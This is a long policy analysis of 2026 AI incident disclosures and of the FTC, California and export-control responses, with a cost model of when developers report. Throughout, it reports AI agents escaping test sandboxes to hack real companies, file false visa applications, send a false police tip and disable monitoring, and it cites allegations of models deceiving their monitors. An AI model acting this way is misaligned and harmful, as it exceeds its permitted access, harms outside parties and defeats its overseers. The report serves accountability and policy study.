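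The incidents also sounded worse as the news spread. The model had filled in a form that anyone could use and had not broken into any State Department system, but Axios' headline called the incidents "breaches". The following week, its reporter Maria Curi quoted the force's description of them as "fraudulent" use of government systems. Filing a false form with a government may be serious even if no security fails, but it calls for a different remedy than a breach does. A test environment with no route to the live website would have stopped the applications, but better defences at the State Department would not have.

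By mid-November the force had not followed its statement with a binding rule.

### The FTC inquiry

An FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating the AI industry, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the non-profit METR. According to Infobae, Reuters called this the first official US law-enforcement action over out-of-control AI agents.

On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. Asking for both incident records and marketing materials suggests the agency is considering a deception case. If a company has already published an account of an incident, the FTC's lawyers know which internal messages to compare with its advertisements.

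The FTC then demanded on 26 October that Anthropic executives testify, and a spokesperson confirmed this to Axios. The spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not confirm whether OpenAI was among those companies. The agency has not named the executives or given a date for the testimony.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already told Reuters in September that reviews of the logs showed the systems following instructions they had received, not acting on their own. Bonta takes almost the opposite view, accusing OpenAI in his complaint of building models that "fail to follow instructions" and try to deceive those who monitor them. But both officials hold the company responsible. If the agents followed instructions, their developer gave them a dangerous task, and if they didn't, it ran models it knew might disobey in a test environment that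 could not hold them. Describing its agents as "rogue" is therefore unlikely to excuse a developer in either official's eyes.

Anthropic filed to go public on the same day the FTC demanded testimony. It warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. It also warned that particular government bodies might target it "disproportionately or selectively" through investigations, enforcement, licensing restrictions, and action against its employees' visas (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump*).

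The filing linked this risk to Anthropic's political engagement and its public statements on AI regulation and safety. In the passages Rahman quotes, the company didn't say that its incident reports had made it a target. Such warnings need careful reading, because lawyers list every risk they can think of so that investors can't later claim they weren't warned. Even so, the filing suggests that Anthropic's lawyers thought its policy positions could lead to enforcement against the company regardless of what its models did.

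By early November, the FTC had announced no case against Anthropic or OpenAI. Myrow noted in mid-November that such investigations can take years.

### Comparing the delays

Officials complained most about late notice in Anthropic's case. The table splits the elapsed time into the periods before and after each developer discovered an incident. In the table, "late September" means 21 to 30 September.

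| | Hugging Face intrusion (OpenAI) | Visa applications (Anthropic) | False police tip (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 11–13 July | One in May, 19 in August | July |
| Developer's discovery | 20 July | Late September | Late September |
| Notice to those affected | Hugging Face already knew | 8 October | By about 9 October |
| Developer's public disclosure | 21 July | 9 October | 9 October |
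| First government response | By August | 9 October | 9 October |
| From incident to discovery | 7 days after it ended | 4 to 5 months for the first; 3 weeks to 2 months for the rest | 2 to 3 months |
| From discovery to publication | 1 day | 9 to 18 days | 9 to 18 days |

Most of the delay came before the developers knew that anything had happened. The first application went unnoticed for at least 16 weeks. Once Anthropic had found the applications, it took 8 to 17 days to tell the State Department. That is longer than the 72 hours New York will allow for reporting critical safety incidents, although these incidents would probably not have qualified. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the delay after discovery.

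Officials can't treat the longer delay in the same way. A company that searches its old logs will find old incidents and look late when it reports them, while a competitor that never checks its logs has nothing to report. But slow detection can itself be a failure. California treats OpenAI's ignorance of its agents' attack as evidence of poor monitoring, and a regulator could reasonably ask why Anthropic's test model could reach a live government website for months without anyone noticing.

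The SI Force answered Anthropic within about a day of the notice to the State Department, but its statement carried no penalty. California filed a lawsuit 118 days after OpenAI's announcement, and by then it could cite the company's own figures and reports.

### Incident, delay or disclosure

When a government acts soon after a developer reports an incident, there are three possible causes: the incident, the delay in reporting it, and the disclosure itself. The timing alone doesn't show that the developer was punished for being honest. Suppose an agent belonging to Larch, the fictional developer, breaks into a hospital's booking system on 1 March. Larch finds out on 1 April and tells the state on 1 May, and the state sues in June. If the state would have sued anyway after a call from the hospital in March, the incident caused the lawsuit. If the state would only have given Larch a warning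 had it reported on 2 April, the delay caused the lawsuit. If nobody would have traced the break-in to Larch without its report, the disclosure was also a cause, though no state would list it among its grounds for suing.

California's suit against OpenAI appears to rest mainly on the incident and the testing practices behind it. In a newsletter on 22 November, Attorney General Bonta wrote that the company "disregarded red flags and failed to keep its models secure", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. The attack was public before OpenAI said anything, so silence would probably not have prevented an investigation. The state makes little of the one day OpenAI took to announce its finding, but relies heavily on the company's alleged failure to answer questions afterwards, which is a complaint about disclosing too little.

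OpenAI's disclosures made the suit broader. If the company had said nothing after July, Bonta could still have sued over Hugging Face, perhaps with evidence from the victim and outside researchers, but he would have found it much harder to allege more than 80 losses of control or to cite the company's own findings that agents could switch off its monitoring.

California's suit includes the Australian intrusion as a further incident. OpenAI's slow detection of the intrusion also counts against the company because it supports the state's argument about monitoring. Neither Myrow nor IBTimes UK lists late notice to Australia among the state's grounds.

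Anthropic's disclosure prompted the government's response. The State Department had received 20 unusual applications and the Philadelphia police a false tip, but neither appears to have connected them to a test of an AI model before Anthropic disclosed it. The SI Force then objected to what the model had done and to how long companies were taking to report such incidents. Anthropic received a public reprimand and a demand for openness, and its competitors received the same instruction to report.

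The FTC demanded testimony 18 days after Anthropic's notice to the State Department. The agency was already investigating Anthropic and had sent similar demands to people at other companies, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the October disclosure led to the demand.

Reports differ on what prompted the FTC inquiry. Infobae, citing Reuters, says it arose from a series of incidents that companies had reported since July. CBS News says only that the agency launched it in the summer. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) says it was under way before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. If so, that disclosure can't have started it. Axios and Reuters could both be right if the FTC began with wider concerns about consumer harm and turned to the incidents as companies reported them. The demands of 14 October fit that explanation, since they cover privacy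 policies and advertising as well as what the agents did.

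## Does enforcement discourage disclosure?

A chilling effect is a fall in reporting caused by fear of the consequences. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress think tank, warned of one within a day of the June order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *'It's not a jailbreak'* (Ma, 2026), he said AI companies might keep more of their models in-house and be less willing to talk to the government about possible vulnerabilities. Anthropic had given officials early access to Mythos and warned them about its hacking abilities, and Murphy thought this openness seemed to have backfired.

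Others made similar arguments while the models were offline. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said Anthropic had invited government scrutiny by "loudly flagging" what Mythos could do. It also warned of a wider chilling effect on American developers, who had no clear guidance on which models they could release or even use internally.

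The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers expect that enforcement may follow a disclosure.
2. They can keep the information from the government if they choose.
3. Silence costs them less, on average, than disclosure.
4. So they disclose less than they otherwise would.

### Whether developers expect enforcement

Developers have good reason to expect enforcement. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the June order created a standing tool that any administration can use against any AI company without showing actual harm. The head of the export-control bureau told a House committee in July that companies now knew about his "tools". When Anthropic filed to go public, its lawyers listed selective enforcement among the company's risks.

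But a developer can expect enforcement without expecting its own disclosures to cause it. Amazon, not Anthropic, gave officials the finding that preceded the June order, so Anthropic couldn't have prevented the order by keeping quiet about the flaw. Murphy conceded that the government might have reached its view of Mythos without Anthropic's warnings. *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises people who saw the order as a response to Anthropic calling its models dangerous rather than to the danger itself. If officials act on a danger however they learn of it, a company benefits from staying silent only if nobody else tells them.

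Developers also can't easily predict which disclosures will lead to enforcement. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach to powerful AI models volatile. Nolan reports that Dean Ball, who served briefly in that administration, couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. If officials were punishing Anthropic in particular, its competitors could keep reporting safely, but if they would have treated any developer the same way, every developer has a reason to disclose less.

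### Whether they can keep the information back

A developer can't hide a released model's capabilities for long, because customers, rivals and researchers can test it. It has more control over what the government learns about an unreleased model. Review of new models under the June executive order is voluntary, though Nolan reports that an administration official told Axios any future model above Mythos's level would have to go through the government first. Even if officials enforced that, a developer could avoid the review by using the model only inside the company, a response Murphy predicted.

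Outsiders may also have lost a way to check developers' claims. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* cites reports that, days after the executive order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. The government would still know what CAISI found, but a journalist or state attorney general could no longer compare those findings with the developer's account.

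A developer can hide an incident only if nobody else has noticed it. OpenAI couldn't have kept the Hugging Face attack secret, but Anthropic could probably have hidden its model's visa applications. If the only outsider who knows about an incident is a testing firm or cloud provider, the developer has to rely on that partner's discretion.

### When disclosure pays

Whether silence is cheaper depends on three quantities:

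- *D* is the cost that follows a disclosure, such as legal fees, a fine or a delayed launch.
- *X* is the extra penalty for concealment, if the company says nothing and somebody finds out.
- *p* is the chance that somebody finds out anyway.

A company pays D if it discloses, D + X if it stays silent and is found out, and nothing if it stays silent and isn't found out. If p is the probability of being found out, silence costs p(D + X) on average, so disclosure is cheaper when p is greater than D/(D + X).

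Suppose Larch, the fictional developer, discovers that one of its agents has broken into a hospital's booking system. Disclosure would cost it $10 million, and concealment would add $40 million to that if the truth came out. Larch therefore gains by disclosing if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 10/(10 + 40), or 20%. Now suppose the government has just treated another developer harshly after a voluntary report, and Larch raises its estimate of the cost of disclosure to $25 million. The threshold rises to 25/(25 + 40), or about 38%. If Larch thinks the chance of discovery is 30%, it would have disclosed before but will now stay silent, which is a chilling effect.

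The government can reverse it by making discovery more likely. Suppose outsiders have a 0.20 chance of finding the incident, and an employee has an independent 0.25 chance of reporting it. The incident stays secret only if neither happens, which has a probability of 0.80 × 0.75, or 0.60. This makes p 0.40, slightly above the new threshold, so silence would cost Larch $26 million on average and disclosure $25 million. Without the chance of an employee report, p would be only 0.20, and X would have to exceed $100 million for disclosure to be cheaper than silence.

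The formula also shows that tougher enforcement doesn't always discourage disclosure. If a government doubled both D and X, Larch's original threshold would stay at 0.20, or 20/(20 + 80). Enforcement discourages disclosure when it raises D by a larger proportion than X. When an agency penalises a company for hiding an incident, it raises X and makes disclosure more attractive to other companies.

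Existing laws set very different values of X. If a report would cost Larch $20 million in delays, California's $1 million fine alone would make disclosure worthwhile only if Larch were more than 95% sure of discovery. A European fine of $600 million would lower that threshold to about 3%.

### What the rule leaves out

The formula doesn't include reputation or conscience. A company that reports its own mistakes may earn some trust from officials and customers, which lowers the real value of D. But it may also become known as the company whose models escape, while rivals with worse problems say nothing. Some executives and engineers will also report a danger because they think they should, even if the calculation comes out against it.

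Uncertainty may matter most, because developers don't know D in advance. Larch's $25 million might be an average of a 90% chance of losing $5 million and a 10% chance of an order that costs $205 million. A small company that couldn't survive the order might stay silent even if disclosure cost less on average. But the penalty for concealment is also uncertain, and a nervous board could just as reasonably decide to disclose.

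Finally, the formula treats every incident as a separate decision. A company that has hidden one incident has more to lose from disclosing the next, because investigators may ask for its old logs.

### How the sum changes for a partner

When a partner reports a flaw in someone else's model, the developer bears most of D. Suppose Larch's cloud provider finds a jailbreak and expects that reporting it would take Larch's model offline. The provider would lose $2 million in sales but gain $3 million as customers switched to its own model. Reporting would leave the provider $1 million better off, even if nobody would ever have learned that it had stayed silent.

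If the provider also owned shares in Larch that would fall by $2.5 million, reporting would cost it $1.5 million overall. It might still report for fear of being blamed. If hackers used the jailbreak and it then emerged that the provider had known, the provider might lose the same $1.5 million plus $10 million in contracts. It would therefore gain by reporting if the chance of this happening were above 1.5/11.5, or about 13%.

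Amazon was closer to this second position, since it had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic. But a partner's threshold is usually lower than the developer's, so enforcement is less likely to stop partners from reporting. The first provider poses the opposite risk, because a company that profits from a rival's shutdown may report too readily or exaggerate what it found. An outside testing firm has neither shares in the developer nor a competing model, but it may depend on the developer for most of its income. For such a firm, D is the loss of a client, and the developer decides how large that loss is.

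### The economic theory of self-reporting

The rule simplifies a model from the economics of law enforcement. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) asked how a government should treat people who report their own harmful acts. Without self-reporting, the government catches a fraction p of those who cause harm and imposes a penalty S on each, so anyone considering a harmful act expects to pay pS for it.

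Now suppose the government offers a penalty slightly below pS to anyone who comes forward. Everyone who has caused harm does better by reporting. The expected penalty for the harmful act is still about pS, so people have almost as much reason to avoid it as before. The government saves money because it no longer has to search for those who report. Those who report also face less risk, because they receive a fixed penalty instead of a chance of a much larger one.

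In the first Larch example, S is $50 million (D + X) and p is 0.20, so pS is $10 million. Leniency rules are meant to keep the cost of disclosure just below that figure, which would get the government the report without making break-ins cheaper for developers.

Two assumptions behind this result fit AI poorly. The first is that the government commits to the lower penalty in advance. American officials have mostly decided how to respond after hearing what happened, and if D is uncertain, reporting no longer offers the certainty that is supposed to attract companies. The second is that the person reporting knows they have caused harm. A driver usually knows when she has hit a parked car, but an AI developer can choose not to search its logs, which may be the only way to learn what its agents did.

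The model also assumes that whoever did the harm is a single decision-maker. In a company, an employee may want to report when executives would rather stay silent. Angelucci and Han, who study corporate crime, note that schemes for companies to report their own offences often also protect the employees involved, but that schemes for employees to report are rare.

### Evidence from pollution and price-fixing

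Researchers have studied self-reporting in fields with much longer enforcement records than AI safety. In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) examined a US Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. They found that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced one of several enforcement measures, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed.

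Recent enforcement probably raised these companies' estimates of p in the rule, and immunity lowered D. The study is evidence against the simple claim that enforcement discourages disclosure. However, regulators tend to pursue facilities with more problems, which also have more to disclose. The researchers could adjust for measurable differences, but they couldn't assign inspections at random.

The clearest numbers come from research on cartels. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) studied 20 years of American criminal price-fixing cases. Midway through that period, in 1993, the Justice Department strengthened its promise of lenient treatment for the first member of a cartel to confess. Miller estimated that the change reduced the rate at which cartels formed by 59% and raised the rate at which the government detected them by 62%. Nobody can count undetected cartels,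 so these figures depend on his mathematical model of how cartels form and collapse.

A cartel member confesses partly because it fears that another member will confess first. A developer that discovers an incident alone has no reason for this fear, so leniency might do less to encourage reporting in AI. The fear could still arise when several companies share a problem, as four AI developers did in 2026.

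Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) reached a less encouraging result in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, which compared violations that companies disclosed under the environmental programme with violations the agency found itself. The disclosed violations were typically minor and more often involved paperwork or reporting failures. A regulator that counted disclosures could have concluded that the programme was working well even if companies were not disclosing their more serious violations.

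### Four developers with the same problem

Several AI developers' models were able to reach the internet during hacking tests run by the security firm Irregular. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies in a closed environment but attacked real ones instead. An Irregular spokesperson said the firm notified all the relevant developers in late July 2026 (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Four companies therefore had to decide at about the same time whether to publish much the same kind of incident.

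| Developer | What its models did | First public statement | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations | 30 July | It had reviewed 141,006 test runs |
| OpenAI | Attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target | 4 August | Five days after Anthropic |
| Meta | Exploited a flaw in an outside company's service | 5 August | The press had reported it that day |
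| Google | Entered three companies' systems | 18 September | A newspaper had asked about it |

*Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) gives the dates for Anthropic and OpenAI. The Information, a technology news site, reported the breach earlier on the day Meta made its statement, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Meta may have been preparing to publish anyway, so the timing doesn't show that the article caused it to disclose the breach. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) reports that Meta said it had learned of the breach from Irregular and would issue a full account once it had the facts.

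Google said nothing publicly about the intrusions for about seven weeks, until the Wall Street Journal asked. It told the newspaper that they didn't warrant disclosure because they had done no harm, and compared them to a "bug bounty" programme, according to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). In a bug bounty, a company invites outsiders to look for flaws in its systems and pays them for any they find. The comparison is weak because Gemini guessed passwords and used other people's credentials to enter companies that apparently hadn't invited anyone. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security startup Corridor, told the newspaper that the larger problem was that models were exceeding their limits and carrying out real cyberattacks.

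Google also didn't regard the incidents as misalignment, the industry's term for a model acting against its developer's intentions. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, the company's reason was that Gemini stopped each time it detected that it had entered a real service. Google would therefore have had little to report under a rule that covered only misalignment, even though Gemini had broken into those services.

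But Google did contact the affected companies, and a spokesperson said it had also notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. The article doesn't identify the authorities or give a date. If Google told them in early August, its public silence was no evidence of reluctance to tell the government, but the case looks much more like concealment if it told them only in September, after the newspaper called.

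The order in which the four companies spoke doesn't fit a simple chilling effect. Anthropic published first, just after it had been through the export-control order. OpenAI published second, when it was already under pressure over Hugging Face. The Straits Times reports that a group of Republican state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve relevant documents. Google, which had faced nothing comparable, waited longest.

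The decision rule can explain this order. Anthropic risked new export controls if it broke its promise to report malicious activity, so its X was unusually high. Journalists and investigators were already examining OpenAI's agents, which raised p for OpenAI. After Anthropic described the problem, reporters had a reason to ask who else had used the same tests, so p rose for the other three companies.

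Other explanations are possible. Anthropic may have a stronger habit of publishing, or it may have finished its review sooner. Google may have thought its incident less newsworthy because, by its own account, its model behaved better than the others. Four companies are too few to tell these explanations apart.

### Why continued disclosure doesn't settle the question

Developers kept disclosing incidents through the summer and autumn. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, set out a voluntary reporting policy and included six incident reports. OpenAI said it would publish some cases before it had finished investigating or fixing them, and it was working on proposals for reporting incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Anthropic reported its visa applications and false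 police tip in October.

These disclosures show that enforcement hasn't stopped voluntary reporting, but they don't rule out that it has discouraged some, because nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents there were. Suppose developers had 10 incidents in the first half of a year and published 5, then had 40 in the second half and published 10. The number of disclosures would have doubled, but the share of incidents disclosed would have fallen from a half to a quarter. AI agents became more capable and more widely used during 2026, so incidents could easily have grown faster than reports.

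The timing also makes this hard to test. The June order concerned a jailbreak, and most of the incident disclosures came before the FTC's demands and California's lawsuit. We can't infer from Anthropic's July report how a developer behaves after seeing a competitor's own figures in a state's complaint. OpenAI was also already facing lawsuits from at least eight states over harm to ChatGPT users, according to the Associated Press, so one more incident report may have added little to its legal exposure. A company with a clean record might decide differently about reporting.

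Silence and delay don't prove that enforcement discourages disclosure either. One of the six incidents in OpenAI's September reports happened eleven months earlier, in October 2025, when a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file in its answer. For the first eight of those months, there was no export-control order to fear. OpenAI says it observed all six incidents in the six months before the reports, so it may not have noticed this one at the time. According to the Indian Express, Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also reported an incident months late. American agencies have much less power over Moonshot, which suggests that companies have other reasons for delay, such as embarrassment, slow detection and the time an investigation takes.

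A better test would need a count of incidents from someone other than the developer. Irregular's records come close, because the firm knew about breaches at all four companies whether or not the companies published them. In a few years, a researcher could use such records to compare the share of incidents that developers disclosed before and after major enforcement actions.

### Testing less, writing less and reporting less

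Enforcement could also discourage disclosure in ways that a count of disclosures would miss. One reader of *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* commented that the order gave AI companies an incentive to under-report what their models can do, or worse, to test them less. Companies that test less would find less to report.

Larch's figures show why a company might be tempted not to search its logs. Suppose D is $25 million, X is $40 million, and the chance of discovery is 0.20. If Larch finds the break-in at the hospital, disclosure costs $25 million and silence costs an average of 0.20 × $65 million, or $13 million. Suppose instead that Larch never searches its logs. If an outsider finds the break-in, Larch can truthfully say it didn't know, and a court might add only $5 million for careless monitoring. The average cost is then 0.20 × $30 million, or $6 million, the lowest of the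 three.

Developers have strong reasons to look for problems anyway. They need to know about a model's faults to sell it safely, and an agent that attacks outsiders may also damage the company that built it. Anthropic reviewed its 141,006 test runs a month after the export controls ended, so fear of what it might find didn't stop it. A government can also increase the legal risk of not looking. California is trying to do this by treating OpenAI's slow detection as evidence against it. A law requiring monitoring would go further, because failing to search would itself be a violation.

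Outsiders would find it harder to notice if developers wrote less down. After seeing California cite OpenAI's statements, a lawyer at another developer might tell engineers to discuss failures by phone, or to leave their guesses about causes out of incident reports. There is no public evidence that a developer has done this since June, but such instructions would seldom become public. Regulators would lose evidence, and engineers would lose records they use to stop failures from happening again.

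Companies can also keep reporting but disclose less. California says OpenAI did this when it gave a total for its losses of control but not the details. Under OpenAI's September policy, researchers refer possible misalignment to senior safety staff, who decide whether to investigate further. That may be a sensible way to sort hundreds of odd results, but it also lets a few people at the company control which incidents get enough attention to become a report. Those people will know how the government responded to the last report.

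## Leniency, confidentiality and safe harbours

Larch, the fictional developer, did better by staying silent when it expected to pay $25 million for disclosing that its agent had broken into a hospital's booking system. A government can lower that cost with a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from some penalties if it reports in a set way. In practice the term covers four different protections, and a company that has only one of them is still exposed in other ways.

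### Four protections

Suppose the agent copied the appointments of 4,000 patients, and Larch reports this to a federal regulator.

- *A lower penalty.* The regulator reduces its fine because Larch came forward. The hospital can still sue, and a newspaper can still ask for the report.
- *A bar on using the report as evidence.* Neither the regulator nor a court may use the report against Larch. But the regulator now knows about the break-in, so it can demand the agent's logs and prove its case from those.
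- *Confidentiality from the public.* Journalists and competitors can't get the report under public-records law. The regulator has read it, though, and can fine Larch.
- *Immunity from suit.* Courts must dismiss claims by the hospital and its patients. The regulator can still restrict Larch's model, and customers may leave when the news gets out.

Federal cyber law gives a company that reports a break-in only narrow immunity from suit. This stops people from suing the company for sending the report, for example because it revealed details of a hospital's systems. Broad immunity would stop them from suing over the break-in itself.

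### Aviation reports to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting programme in 1975. An airline crash the year before had shown how little information people in aviation shared, according to *NASA ASRS Reports* by AOPA, an American pilots' association. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send their reports to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them.

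The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how NASA handles safety reports. NASA staff first screen each report. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, with the names left in. They remove the names from all other reports and return a time-stamped strip with the reporter's details to the reporter, keeping no copy. NASA sends the FAA urgent warnings without names and publishes its general findings.

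Except for crimes and accidents, the FAA may not use a report in an enforcement action. It may still learn of the same mistake from somebody else, such as a controller who saw it. In that case it can record a violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the person meets four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
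- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the past five years
- the person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it

The returned strip proves that the person reported in time.

The programme has received over 1.5 million reports, according to the flight-training site Boldmethod, and the FAA says NASA has never breached confidentiality. These figures show that people trust the programme enough to use it, but they don't measure how many accidents it has prevented.

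AI regulators would find two parts of this model hard to copy. Removing a pilot's name protects them because thousands of others could have made the same mistake, but only a handful of developers could have built an agent that hacked a hospital, so an anonymous report about it could still reveal its source. The programme's protection also doesn't cover accidents, whereas most types of critical safety incident defined in SB 53 involve deaths, injuries or catastrophes. A similar scheme for AI would suit near-misses and unexploited jailbreaks better, and state laws mostly leave these out.

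### Self-disclosure to the export-control bureau

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which restricted Fable 5, may reduce penalties for companies that report their own export violations. Under its *Voluntary self-disclosure* regulation, a company first sends a short notice. If the violation is significant, the company then has 180 days to send a full account with supporting documents. BIS recommends that the company search the previous five years of its records. BIS usually closes minor cases within 60 days, with a warning letter or no action.

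In a significant case, the disclosure counts in the company's favour, but the bureau decides how much. The company gets no credit if the government already had the information from another source and had opened an inquiry. The bureau can still refer the case for criminal prosecution, and the policy gives the company no rights it can enforce in court. A company that finds a significant violation and deliberately does not disclose it can expect a heavier penalty, which adds to the incentive to report.

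The bureau's guidelines once gave percentage ranges for some penalty reductions. It removed them in BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024). According to Steptoe's *BIS promulgates enforcement and voluntary self disclosure policies of critical importance*, the bureau argued that they had confused companies about what they were entitled to. Removing the ranges gave the bureau more discretion but made the benefit harder to predict, and the economic case for self-reporting depends on companies knowing the penalty in advance.

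Disclosures rose after the bureau began to revise its policies in 2022. WTTL's *Voluntary Self Disclosure Changes Codified* reports that the bureau received nearly 30% more significant self-disclosures in the twelve months after it announced its changes than in the previous twelve. Industry tips that investigators could pursue rose by nearly 20%. But the United States also tightened its controls on Russia and on advanced chips for China in 2022, so the increases may partly reflect companies having more rules to break.

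*Should We Voluntarily Self-Disclose* (Long, 2026) compares four cases from 2023 to 2026. Penalties were $500,000 and $1 million for the two companies that disclosed, and about $253 million and $300 million for the two that didn't. Long notes that the violations differed in severity, so the gap doesn't measure the value of disclosing. Companies with small violations also have less to fear from coming forward.

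This policy would not have helped Anthropic in June, because it covers breaches of export rules and a jailbreak isn't one. Even if Anthropic had reported the flaw before Amazon did, the bureau could have imposed the same licence requirement. The policy might help a developer that was already under such a requirement and accidentally gave a foreign engineer access.

### The federal cyber laws

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators", meaning technical details such as a software flaw or a way past a security control. The U.S. Code exempts this information from public-records requests and allows officials to use it only for listed purposes. These include prosecuting certain crimes, such as computer fraud, but not regulating a company's "lawful activities". Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), courts must dismiss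 any suit against a private company for sharing information as the act prescribes.

Congress now renews the act for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026. The act lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a long-term renewal over concerns about free speech. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the act to 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026).

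Another lapse could directly affect reports about AI. Industry groups told House leaders in July that Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, depends on the act's protections. Gold Eagle appears to be the clearinghouse that Trump's June executive order called for. However, the 2025 lapse seems to have had little effect on how much companies shared, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). But that lapse was short, and companies may have expected Congress to renew the act, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if the protections ended for good.

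The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 gives stronger protection to companies that must report attacks. The U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* bars federal, state and local governments from using information obtained solely from a company's report to regulate or penalise that company, unless they accept these reports in place of the ones they require themselves. Nobody may use the report, or any document the company created only to prepare it, in court.

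The protection still has gaps. A state can act on what it learns about the incident from the press. Lawyers can obtain logs and emails that the company would have created anyway. The immunity covers only lawsuits based solely on the submission of the report, so customers can sue over the incident itself. Federal investigators may use the report to pursue a crime arising from the incident, though they would have to prove it with other evidence.

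Nobody can yet measure what the 2022 act achieves, because its reporting duties are not in force. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White* (2026). The proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

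Congress wrote both acts mainly with the victims of attacks in mind. The 2015 act's limit on regulation protects lawful activity, which may not include a break-in by a developer's own agent. A jailbreak also does not fit the act neatly, because the control it gets past mainly protects outsiders from the model rather than the developer's computers from intruders.

### What AI law offers

American AI laws offer reporting companies much less protection than the older schemes do.

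| | Lower penalty | Bar on use against the reporter | Confidentiality | Immunity from suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation reports to NASA | Waived, on conditions | Yes, except crimes and accidents | Names removed, with the same exceptions | None |
| Export-control self-disclosure | Possible, not guaranteed | None | Not part of the policy | None |
| 2015 cyber act | None | Covers lawful activity only | Exempt from records requests | For sharing |
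| 2022 cyber act | None | Yes, if the report is the only source | Exempt from records requests | For reporting |
| California SB 53 | None | None | Exempt from records requests | None |
| New York RAISE Act | None | None | Exempt from records requests | None |

SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but the state may share them with the federal government and other state agencies, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. New York's exemption is similar. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the state's AI office may consider risks to trade secrets, public safety and national security when it passes on a report, but it doesn't have to. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which a state senator introduced in February 2026, also combined a reporting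 duty with an exemption from records requests.

The EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive from developers. When the European Commission sets a fine for the developer of a general-purpose model, it considers how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments made under the Code of Practice. The Act sets no discount for a developer that reports its own breach.

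An exemption from public records requests only stops the public from getting the report from the state. California's attorney general can still read it and sue. The FTC can demand the company's own copy, and a victim's lawyers can ask for it during a lawsuit. For example, OpenAI's count of its loss-of-control incidents went from the attorney general's office into a public complaint.

A promise from one authority also doesn't bind the others. California could offer a developer leniency but couldn't stop the Commerce Department from restricting the developer's model. The export-control bureau can't even promise that the Justice Department won't prosecute. Congress can bind state governments, as it did in the 2022 act, but it hasn't done so for AI incidents. A developer deciding whether to report therefore has to guess how several authorities will react.

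The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in Congress in June 2025, offers broader immunity in return for a different kind of disclosure. It would protect developers from some civil suits over errors that arise when professionals such as doctors use their models, provided the developers publish documents explaining how the model works and where it falls short. The immunity would not cover recklessness. Because the bill rewards companies for describing a model's limits in public, it would do little to encourage a confidential report about a model that had escaped.

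### What a shield gains and what it costs

The best argument for barring the use of safety reports against the companies that file them is that the most useful parts of a report often carry the most legal risk. If an engineer suspects that the team skipped a check, other developers need to know, but a plaintiff's lawyer could also use that suspicion in a lawsuit. A company that knows nobody can use the report against it has less reason to leave the suspicion out.

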